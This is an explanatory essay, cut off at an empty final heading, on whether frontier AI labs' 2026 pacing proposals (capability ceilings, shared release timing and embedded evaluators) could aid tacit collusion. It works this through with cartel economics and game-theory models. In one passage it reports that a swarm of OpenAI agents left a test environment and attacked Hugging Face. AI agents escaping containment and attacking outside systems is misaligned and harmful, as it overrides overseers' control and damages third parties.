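# Joint capability limits and release coordination among AI labs as aids to tacit collusion

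## Tacit collusion, facilitating practices and the labs' pacing proposals

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms, without an agreement, keep prices up, or output or quality down, because each expects the others to respond to any competitive move. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly in markets with few sellers. It became relevant to artificial intelligence in 2026, when the heads of several frontier labs (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far) called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and some offered to let outside evaluators observe from inside their companies. Their stated reason was safety, but these firms sell competing products, so a common slowdown would also restrain competition.

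### Two petrol stations

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each buys fuel at £1.40 a litre and sells it at £1.50. They split the local drivers equally, and each sells 5,000 litres a day for a profit of £500. Their prices could match for at least three reasons.

The owners may have met and agreed on £1.50, which makes them an express cartel. Or they may never have spoken, but each can see the other's sign and knows what would happen if it dropped its price to £1.49. The cheaper station would serve every driver and earn £900 a day instead of £500 until its neighbour reacted. If the neighbour reacted within an hour, the extra profit would be about £17, and a price war might then wipe out the £500 a day that each used to earn. Tacit collusion is when neither station cuts its price for this reason. The third explanation is ordinary parallel behaviour, in which the wholesale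 price rose by five pence last week and both owners passed on the same increase.

The outcome depends largely on the neighbour noticing within an hour. If the neighbour had taken a month to notice, the cheaper station would have gained about £12,000 first, and the temptation to cut its price would have been hard to resist. Economists call such a break from the common restraint a defection. The detection lag is the time between a defection and the others learning of it.

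A facilitating practice is conduct that makes collusion easier to reach, monitor or enforce, without itself fixing a price or quantity. A trade association that circulates a recommended price can help rivals reach terms by giving them all the same number to settle on. A website that lists each filling station's price minute by minute can help them detect a defection, and a standing promise to match any rival's lower price can help them punish one by making retaliation automatic. These practices also have innocent uses. Drivers like price websites, and a recommended price may save a small owner some work, so economists have to examine what a practice does in a particular market.

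### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. Section 1 requires an agreement between separate parties, so a firm that raises its price or slows its research on its own does not violate it.

Courts judge agreements by two main standards. Under the per se rule, they condemn an agreement without inquiry into its effects because agreements of that kind, such as price fixing, almost always harm customers. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. The choice of standard would matter greatly for a pact among AI labs. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such a pact, warned that opponents could characterise it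 as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A contributor to Lawfare, a site on law and security, had earlier proposed that the two federal antitrust agencies announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

Before the 2026 proposals, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described concern inside the labs that safety work with a competitor might attract antitrust scrutiny. It quoted a request by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for guidance on what the law permits.

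### From the staff letter to the first essay

Anthropic also made the first explicit call by a frontier lab for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* dated to 4 June 2026. Lawfare quoted the company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This was a loose expectation about its own conduct, with no date or specified limit.

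On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,224, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They asked Washington to back international work on technical and institutional tools that could, if needed, slow the AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. They did not ask any company to slow down at that moment, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and they promised nothing about their own employers. Sam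 Altman, who heads OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording, so the letter does show rivals working on a common text, although that text asks a government to support work on tools.

State legislators soon asked for more. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing. They were explicitly requesting an agreement among competitors. Two days later, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Pachocki, who had something looser in mind. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until shared safety bars existed.

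Most of the later debate refers to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. Amodei argued that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, for two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build the next generation of AI systems, which he thought had sharply accelerated progress since the summer. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Under his proposal, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and third parties would confirm that they had. He was explicit that this does not mean halting training.

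He proposed three steps, and they commit different people to very different things:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its models and training. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and without conditions. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, except that the company could remove sensitive information.
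- Frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Here Anthropic made a proposal to its rivals and no promise of its own.
- Democratic governments would attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. No company can carry out this step.

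Infobae concluded that the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was letting outsiders examine it, and that any actual slowing depended on others. The implications for collusion are mixed. Admitting inspectors restrains nothing by itself, but it sets up a means of verification that a later restraint would need. Amodei described the evaluators as the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable.

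The antitrust waiver also belongs to the second step. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would require government support. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an essay hostile to the plan, quoted him on the need for a "narrow waiver" for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, took these conversations to include talks on joint limits to the pace of development. If so, the waiver is broader than it sounds, because executives who negotiate a common pace can hardly avoid discussing when a rival's next product will arrive, whereas engineers who compare methods for testing a model need to know little about it.

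### The replies

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support within hours. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* shows that some of this support had little substance. Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators with employee-level access. Musk wrote only "Dario is right" and outlined no policy. Hassabis, by Miller's account, endorsed a variation on the proposal. OpenAI thus joined Anthropic in making a specific commitment on evaluators, but nobody who replied promised to slow by a stated amount. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the call for a common slowdown, although his chief scientist had signed the July letter.

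Two days after the essay, Altman published a longer statement. Commentators often take his remark on antitrust out of context and shorten it to a refusal to wait for an exemption. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes it more fully. He saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence", meaning public confidence that American companies would act responsibly. His examples were independent auditors and the safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a particular step is safe enough to take) that OpenAI now writes before large training runs. A company can do that sort of work by itself. He too insisted that pacing does not mean stopping, although he accepted that it would slow progress somewhat.

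Other parts of the record point towards joint work. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* reported that Altman looked forward to collaborating with colleagues across the industry on the best version of these standards. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) traced how this sequence became central to *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action that four consumers filed on 18 September. Lehane's confirmation does not by itself establish whether the labs had been working on a shared format for safety cases or on how fast each company may improve its products, which would be a very different matter.

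### The autumn and the second essay

President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Yet at the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei later described it as advocating industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord concerns oversight and is the closest thing to a joint commitment that the year produced.

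A more technical proposal followed in November. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, called on other labs to do the same, and suggested perplexity as a measure for pacing. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's call does not oblige any lab to slow down or to publish. If the other labs did publish, each could use the figures to track its rivals' progress, much as a petrol station owner can see the prices posted across the road. The comparison would need some care, since perplexity also depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into pieces.

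In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) focused on legislation. He wanted any federal law to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of the frontier in general. He still considered a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Unlike the first essay, the second also describes restraints that Anthropic had already placed on its own capability work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) listed them. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would extend the delay if its security and alignment work had not progressed enough. It held back the general release of new frontier models until it could better flag misuse. It also committed to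 wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help develop its successors, though the model may do safety work in the meantime. Amodei asked Congress to impose a similar waiting period of 60 to 90 days on the whole industry. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait, as one would expect from a firm that worries about falling behind.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical software engineer objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the new one. He still believed that something had moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its pre-listing prospectus, filed on 26 October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI had both let evaluators in, thezvi judged, but without the full employee-like access the labs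 had promised.

### Pauses that needed no rival's consent

OpenAI had by then shown that a lab can pause work without an agreement with its rivals. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. According to Holland & Knight, it also slowed its broader development work and paused work on Astra, its next-generation model. OpenAI gave the length of the halt in its deployment-focused training as two weeks. It neither asked rivals to pause nor made its own pause conditional on theirs. Anthropic had done something comparable earlier in the year. By Amodei's account, quoted by Tech Trenches, it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

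These pauses are economically very different from collusion. A colluding firm holds back because it expects the others to do the same, and its restraint is profitable only if they do. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a delay while their competitors remained free to overtake them, and Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Even if several labs slowed down in the same months, that would be weak evidence of collusion, because they had all read about the same attack, as both petrol stations had received the same wholesale bill. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

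The labs did not visibly slow together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two further models on 9 November. Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 releases from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and thezvi recorded new releases from OpenAI in the same month. These dates rule out a general halt to releases, but they are an imperfect guide to the pace of training, because a model released in November reflects training decisions made months earlier. A slowdown in training during the autumn might not become visible until 2027.

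### Safety measure or cartel

The labs' own case for acting together rests on a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab may prefer a world in which all slow down to one in which all race, but each gains by racing whatever the others do, so they all race. Axios reported that the July signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the inability of any one lab to ease off, and the experts Nolan spoke with thought labs needed neutral, government-backed verification that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time. On this reading, coordination corrects a market failure. The harm from an uncontrolled AI system would fall largely on people who are neither the lab's customers nor its shareholders, so competition gives the lab too little reason to prevent it. Common limits would bring each company closer to the caution it would choose if it did not have to fear the others, and evaluators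 would check that companies kept to those limits.

The opposing reading starts from the same facts. Two petrol stations also face a prisoner's dilemma, since both would do better charging £1.50 but each is tempted to charge £1.49. An essay in The American Conservative argued that training costs were driving the labs into losses, and that pacing would let them trim their investments without fear of "being overtaken by hungrier competitors". It compared the labs to the American railways, whose cartels lobbied for the publication of rates because published rates exposed any member that secretly undercut the rest. On this view, embedded evaluators would have much the same effect by exposing what each lab was doing. The essay also complained that newcomers would be excluded, because regulation would burden them more than rich incumbents. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have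 raised a related doubt about the waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Exclusion is a separate harm from collusion, but collusion lasts longer in a market closed to newcomers.

Amodei wrote in the first essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase that fits both accounts. A safety researcher can read it as removing the main obstacle to caution, while an antitrust lawyer can read it as describing what a cartel does for its members. They can disagree without disputing the labs' sincerity, and Stan noted that even the *Buist* complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Whatever the labs' motives, an arrangement can soften competition, reduce risk, or do both. Which reading is right depends on what exactly the labs restrain, what they learn about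 each other in the process, and whether customers lose more from slower progress than the public gains in safety.

The proposals contain three practices that could help the labs collude. The first is a capability ceiling, a common limit on how capable a model may be, or how fast it may improve, until stated conditions are met. This could give rivals terms that they would otherwise struggle to settle on. The second is shared timing, which includes coordinated pauses and common waiting periods before a lab uses or releases a new model. Each company could then know when it need not fear a rival's launch. The third is mutual disclosure, through embedded evaluators, exchanged safety cases or published training figures. Disclosure could shorten the detection lag from the months before a rival's new model appears to something much closer to the hour in the petrol station example.

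## Why agreements to hold back break down, and what keeps them stable

A shared capability ceiling, release timetable or flow of information can soften competition only if rivals keep to the restraint it supports. Often they do not, because each firm would earn more by breaking the restraint while the others observe it. Economists have studied for sixty years when firms resist that temptation, and most of their results hold whether the firms want higher prices or safer products. The main exception is for firms that fear the consequences of breaking the restraint themselves.

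### Agreeing, detecting and enforcing

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that the firms in a small industry would like to collude, and asked why they so often fail. The firms must first agree on terms, including different prices for different customers, because customers vary in size and urgency and the most profitable scheme charges them accordingly. They must then detect members who secretly undercut those terms. They must also enforce the terms, although Stigler thought this would largely follow from detection, since rivals can match any price cut they know about. If they detect cheating slowly or only some of the time, they have to set prices close to the competitive level, so that nobody has much to gain by cheating.

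Secret discounts become harder to hide as a cheater gives them to more customers. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of discovering each discounted sale. By Stigler's arithmetic, a firm that gives the discount to 100 customers has a 63% chance of exposure, and at 1,000 customers exposure is almost certain. He therefore expected collusion to work better against many small buyers than against a few large ones. He also expected it to work well against governments, which open sealed bids in public and so show every bidder what the others bid.

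A lab that secretly trains a model faster than a pact allows is harder to catch than Stigler's price cutter, who has to tell customers about the discount. The main evidence of a secret price cut is that customers switch sellers, but no customer needs to know about the lab's model until its release, which may be months later. Stigler also noted that some colluding groups had inspected one another's accounts, and that even this gave only limited assurance. Outside evaluators could help detect a breach sooner, but they may have the same limitation.

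### The repeated-game condition

Even perfect detection deters cheating only if firms expect to lose something when they are caught. In 1971, the economist James Friedman proposed a strategy that creates such a loss. As Green and Porter (1984) describe it in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, each firm produces its agreed share until the market price falls below the level that full compliance would yield. Each firm then infers that someone has cheated, and from then on produces as much as it would have without collusion. If firms care enough about future profit, none of them gains by cheating.

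It is possible to say exactly how much is enough. Let πC be a firm's profit per period while all hold back, πD its profit in a period when it defects and the others do not, and πN its profit once everyone competes. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a pound of profit in the next period is worth to the firm today. A firm that holds back for ever earns πC in every period, which is worth πC/(1 − δ) today. A firm that defects earns πD once and πN ever after, which is worth πD + δπN/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as profitable if

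πC/(1 − δ) ≥ πD + δπN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN).

The critical discount factor is the least weight firms must give to future profit for the restraint to hold. It equals the profit from defecting minus the profit from colluding, divided by the profit from defecting minus the profit from competing. If defecting earns 10, colluding 5 and competing 2, the factor is (10 − 5)/(10 − 2), or 0.625. Defection would be more profitable only for a firm that discounted next period's profit at a rate above 60%.

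Few firms are that impatient, but δ also depends on whether the firm expects the arrangement to last. A firm that discounts at 10% a year has a δ of about 0.91 if each period is a year. If it also sees a one-in-three chance each year that a newcomer or a new technology will end the arrangement, its effective δ drops to about 0.61, and the pact fails. A pact with more members needs a higher δ, because each member has a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) gives the condition for an industry in which a cheater can capture the whole market for one period, which works out to a δ of at least 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five.

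Suppose next that the others take k periods to discover the defection and respond, so that the defector earns πD k times before competition resumes. The same algebra gives

δ^k ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN).

At k = 3, δ must reach about 0.855, the cube root of 0.625. Defection is then profitable for any firm that discounts at more than about 17% a period, compared with 60% at k = 1. A larger gain from defecting also raises the required δ. If defecting earns 30, perhaps because the new model would win most of the market, δ must reach 25/28, or about 0.89, even when rivals respond after a single period. These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate any lab's profits.

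### False alarms and booms

In Friedman's scheme nobody cheats, so nobody ever retaliates. Real industries have price wars, and Green and Porter explained them by supposing that firms can see the market price but not one another's output. The price may fall because a rival has overproduced or because demand is weak. The firms settle on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to colluding. A firm that produces slightly more than its share gains some profit but makes a price war slightly more likely. The scheme is stable when the expected loss from a price war offsets that gain.

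In Green and Porter's model, price wars break out even though no firm has cheated and every firm knows it. Firms still fight them because if they forgave every low price, nothing would deter overproduction. Imperfect information therefore makes collusion more costly but doesn't rule it out. However, Green and Porter doubted that firms would often arrive at such a complicated scheme spontaneously, and thought it more natural to assume an explicit agreement.

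Labs watching one another would have the same difficulty. If a rival's new model is much better than expected, the rival may have broken the pact or may just have had a good idea. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 may be unlucky, but a player who loses at the same rate over 1,000 rounds, 400 in all, should suspect the die. Each frontier lab releases only a few major models a year, so its rivals have little evidence to go on. If they relied on released models alone, they would have to overlook some real breaches or sometimes resume racing when no one had broken the pact.

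Agreements to hold back are also harder to sustain when demand is high. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, pointed out that a defector gains at today's demand but is punished in later periods, when demand may be ordinary. Take the earlier profits of 10, 5 and 2, with δ at 0.8. Defection gains a firm 5 now and costs it 3 in every later period, a loss worth 12 today, so the firm holds back. If a boom triples this period's profits but not later ones, defection gains 15 and still costs 12. The firms can then sustain their agreement only by colluding less during the boom, for instance by lowering the collusive price. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this in the railways of the 1880s, the car industry of the 1950s and the price of cement.

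Their result depends on the boom being temporary. In later models that Levenstein and Suslow survey, high demand today makes high demand tomorrow more likely, which raises the value of future collusion, and price wars come in downturns instead. Collusion may therefore be more stable in an industry that expects years of growth than the example suggests. But if the labs faced a sudden, exceptional prize, they could not safely copy the cartel's remedy. If more valuable models are also more dangerous, a safety pact that relaxed its limit whenever the next model looked unusually valuable would relax it when it mattered most.

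### A lead that outlasts the punishment

A petrol station that cuts its price loses its advantage once its neighbour matches the cut, but a lab that defects may still have the better model after its rivals find out. This changes the condition more than a long lag does. If πL is the defector's profit in each period after the others resume racing, it replaces πN, and δ must be at least (πD − πC)/(πD − πL). With πL at 2, as before, the minimum is 0.625. If the lead keeps the defector's profit at 4, the minimum rises to 0.83. At 5 it reaches 1, because the defector then earns as much under punishment as it did by holding back. Above 5, no discount factor is high enough, and patience works against the pact because a patient firm values a lasting lead more highly.

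A temporary lead is less destructive and has the same effect as a longer detection lag. If the defector stays ahead for ten periods and earns 10 in each, it doesn't matter whether its rivals were unaware of the defection or unable to catch up. In both cases δ must reach about 0.954 for the agreement to hold, so a firm that discounts future profits at more than 5% a period will defect.

AI-driven AI research could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If a better model speeds up work on its successor, the defector's head start grows during the race that was supposed to punish it. Axios reported that when Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June 2026, it disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. The share of code a model writes does not measure how much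 faster research goes, but if models do speed up research a lot, that would raise both πD and πL. It would probably also lower δ, because firms would be less likely to expect later rounds in which they could be punished. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observed that very rapid progress would widen the gaps between companies and make development more like a game that they play only once.

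Some leads may not compound. The same paper noted that late movers can benefit from the front-runner's research and often do better than pioneers. Amodei put Anthropic's lead with Mythos at only several months. Much depends on how early the other labs learn of a defection, because they may still be able to close a lead that has had little time to grow. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reached a compatible conclusion about pacts between states. In its simple model, the most stable agreement is the one that adds least to the first defector's chance of winning the race.

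### When defection frightens the defector

In the example so far, the labs care only about profit. Suppose now that racing also creates a risk of catastrophe, which lowers a lone defector's expected payoff by 6, from 10 to 4. That is less than the 5 it earns by holding back, so holding back is its best reply to a rival that holds back, even without the threat of punishment.

This does not settle what the lab will do if its rival races. Assume that the expected loss of 6 falls on both labs as soon as either one races, and that a lab which holds back alone earns no commercial profit. Each lab then faces these payoffs:

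| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab holds back** | 5 | −6 |
| **Lab races** | 4 | −4 |

If the rival races, the danger exists whatever the lab does, and racing gains the lab 2. Racing by both is therefore a second equilibrium, although both labs would much prefer the one in which they hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each lab is willing to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. With the payoffs in the table, it must think the chance of that is at least two in three. At exactly two in three, holding back and racing have the same expected payoff. If the expected loss were 8 instead of 6, a chance of 40% would be enough. The racing equilibrium disappears if a second racer adds more than 2 to each lab's expected loss, because a lab then does better by holding back even when its rival races.

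Restraint that depends on what rivals do is weak evidence of a cartel, because a colluding firm and a frightened lab in an assurance game both hold back only if they expect the others to. Only the colluding firm would defect if it could do so once without retaliation, but an outsider who sees both holding back cannot observe this directly.

The loss of 6 has to be one the lab expects to bear itself. Harm to the public counts only if the lab cares about it or has to pay for it, and Askell and colleagues noted that a company may give too little weight to disasters that cost more than it could ever pay. Labs may also disagree about the danger. A lab that puts the expected loss at 3 would earn 7 by defecting, so it still faces a prisoner's dilemma while its more worried rival faces an assurance game. The threat of a renewed race can restrain this lab even if it values future payoffs less than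 a purely commercial pact would require. If every lab raced, it would get 2 − 3, or −1, so its critical discount factor is (7 − 5)/(7 + 1), or 0.25.

Askell and colleagues, all of whom then worked at OpenAI, identified five conditions that favour cooperation on safety. One is high trust, meaning that a lab assigns a high probability to its rival's restraint. The other four concern payoffs. Cooperation is more likely when labs gain a lot from mutual restraint, when a lab that holds back alone loses little, when a lab that races alone gains little, and when all labs lose a lot if everyone races. Askell and colleagues stressed that companies cooperating in this way can still compete in research. That is easy to accept for a common testing standard but harder for a limit on the pace of improvement, which restricts the research competition itself.

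*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma on different grounds, arguing that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. It also warns readers to rely on the order of the payoffs in such tables rather than on the numbers. That applies to the table above, where the threshold of two in three depends on the exact figures.

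Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) developed the argument into a full dynamic model within two weeks of Amodei's first essay. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from a complete stop to a common maximum speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profits, so public harm plays no part in their restraint.

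The outcome depends on the effective rate of disaster when the firms race. In one illustration, safety research moves at half the maximum speed, and the model's two cutoffs for the disaster rate are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because they would lose more in profit than the reduction in risk is worth. Above 1, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between the two, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the assurance game. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

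Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens when each firm can hide a model until it deploys it. In the middle range, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. If the risk is constant once capability has passed the safety threshold, their formula puts this maximum at about 0.09 units of time for a disaster rate of 0.6 and about 0.61 for a rate of 0.9, so raising the rate by half makes the maximum lag roughly seven times as long. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is moderate, and labs that feared disaster enough could keep pacing without it.

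The model gives both firms the same fixed maximum speed, so a leader can never pull further away from a rival that is also racing. This assumption leaves out AI-driven research and may overstate how effective punishment is. The most profitable cooperation is also not always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for some parameter values, the firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. A profitable arrangement among labs could therefore stabilise competition without removing the danger.

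A lab that has fallen behind may need more than assurance to keep to an agreement. In the model's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down, if it finds this worthwhile, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. A pact that froze every lab's position would give followers a stronger motive to break it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect among players who chose between safe and unsafe development over nine rounds on average. An unsafe move saved a cost of 1 and took the player 1.5 steps towards a prize of 100, instead of one step. Without a disaster, two players who always chose unsafe moves would expect 68 each, compared with 59 for two who always chose safe ones. Mutual safety has the higher expected payoff once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%, but the unsafe move still looks better in any single round.

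Customers can also push developers toward restraint. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer that neglects safety may be found out. If it is, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. This loss works like the punishment in Friedman's strategy, but rivals don't have to impose it.

### How long real cartels last

Cartels have varied widely in how long they last, which fits neither the view that collusion always collapses nor the view that patient firms can always sustain it. Levenstein and Suslow compared studies of hundreds of cartels, some legal and some prosecuted, and found average lifetimes of between 3.7 and 10 years, with about five years typical. Among 42 international cartels from the 1990s, many lasted only one year, and about twice as many lasted between four and six. In a separate set of 19 industries with detailed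 case histories, the median lifetime was six years, but a few cartels that lasted for decades raised the mean to fourteen. The diamond cartel lasted about a century before it first broke down.

Secret cheating ended only three of the 50 cartel episodes in the case histories, although it is the main problem in the theory. Entry by new competitors ended just over a third, and bargaining problems ended about a quarter. In four statistical samples of 23 to 71 cartel episodes each, between 24% and 59% of breakdowns were attributed to internal conflict, but these figures combine cheating with open disagreement over terms. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that cheating rarely destroyed successful cartels because members had invested heavily in monitoring, often through regular reports to one another or to a third party.

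This evidence is limited because the samples consist of cartels that prosecutors pursued or that historians could study from surviving records. Almost all of it concerns explicit agreements on prices or markets, so it may overstate how long a tacit understanding would last. A cartel's long life also does not prove that it had a large effect, since some cartels continued on paper without changing prices much.

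The record of past cartels suggests that, for a pact among AI labs, outsiders and bargaining deserve more attention than most discussions of secret defection give them. A developer outside the pact would take customers from its members, as an entrant does to a cartel, and could also create the danger that the members were holding back to avoid. Bargaining would be difficult because a common limit would burden some labs more than others. A leader would want to preserve its position, while a follower would want time to catch up. The labs would also have to renegotiate as the technology changed, which happens much faster in AI than it did in potash or cement.

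Levenstein and Suslow's later paper, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), qualifies the theory's account of punishment and patience. It found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may not be the cause, since weak cartels may have more cheating to punish. Changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. A lab that urgently needs a new model to raise money might therefore abandon a pact that a richer rival would keep.

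## Capability ceilings as a limit on quality and spending

Most of the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied restrained prices or divided markets. A capability ceiling would instead limit product quality and leave each lab free to set its own prices. It would also limit spending, because labs pay for new training runs mainly to sell something better than they sell now. Whether this would soften competition depends on what the ceiling measures and which labs it holds back.

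### What a ceiling could measure

Amodei's first essay did not specify what form the limit would take. According to Holland & Knight, he suggested several things the labs might restrict together, including the computation used to train a model (training compute) and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. The firm also described a checkpoint at which a developer would have to satisfy agreed safety certifications before developing a model further or deploying it. The checkpoint might apply, for example, once a model could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate.

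A limit on training compute is the least selective of these. A model learns tax law and computer intrusion in the same training run, so limiting the size of the run holds back harmless abilities along with dangerous ones. It also limits spending most directly. But its effect on quality would weaken over time, because labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation. They can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. Labs would still compete on efficiency, which rivals can observe less easily than the size of a data centre.

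A ceiling on the score in a dangerous-capability test is narrower. A lab could, in principle, keep improving its model's translation or legal drafting without coming near the limit. The effect on its products depends largely on how far the dangerous ability overlaps with abilities that customers pay for. Finding a software flaw to attack it takes much the same skill as finding it to repair it, and programming is one of the main things the labs sell. A strict ceiling on this skill could therefore damage an important product while barely affecting a model that people use to plan meals.

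A checkpoint also gives labs an incentive to do safety work, since the first lab to meet the conditions can proceed before the others. They lose this incentive if none may proceed until all have qualified.

A limit on the rate of improvement needs a common measure of general capability, such as the perplexity figures that OpenAI proposed for pacing. The better the measure tracks overall capability, the more fully the limit restricts commercial quality. The limit also tends to preserve the order of the labs, because a leader and a follower that both improve at the maximum permitted rate stay the same distance apart. A restriction on using AI in AI research, by contrast, slows one method of improvement, and a lab can still sell the best model that its human researchers can produce.

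Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that collaboration would not make the labs' products alike, because each lab would still build on its own strengths. This is plausible for joint testing, since each company still decides how good its model should be, but less plausible for a ceiling on general capability, which takes away much of that decision.

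### What the labs could save

A capability ceiling would most obviously benefit the labs by letting them train fewer or smaller models. Their existing models would also earn money for longer. Suppose a lab spends £600 million training a model that then brings in £100 million a month after running costs. If competition forces the lab to replace the model after 12 months, it makes a profit of £600 million, or £50 million a month. If a ceiling lets the lab wait 18 months, the profit rises to £1.2 billion, or about £67 million a month.

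These invented figures assume that an ageing model keeps earning at the same rate. If its average earnings over the 18 months fell below about £83 million a month, the lab would do worse than it did before the ceiling. Earnings might fall because customers moved to a developer outside the pact, or because the labs in the pact competed harder on price once they had stopped competing on quality.

A capability ceiling could also protect the leading lab from being overtaken by a rival with a better model. A lab that expects to lose its lead within months has to recover its training costs quickly and may start its next training run earlier than it would like. A ceiling that the leader has already reached removes this threat as long as the other labs comply with it.

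### Why a ceiling can lower prices

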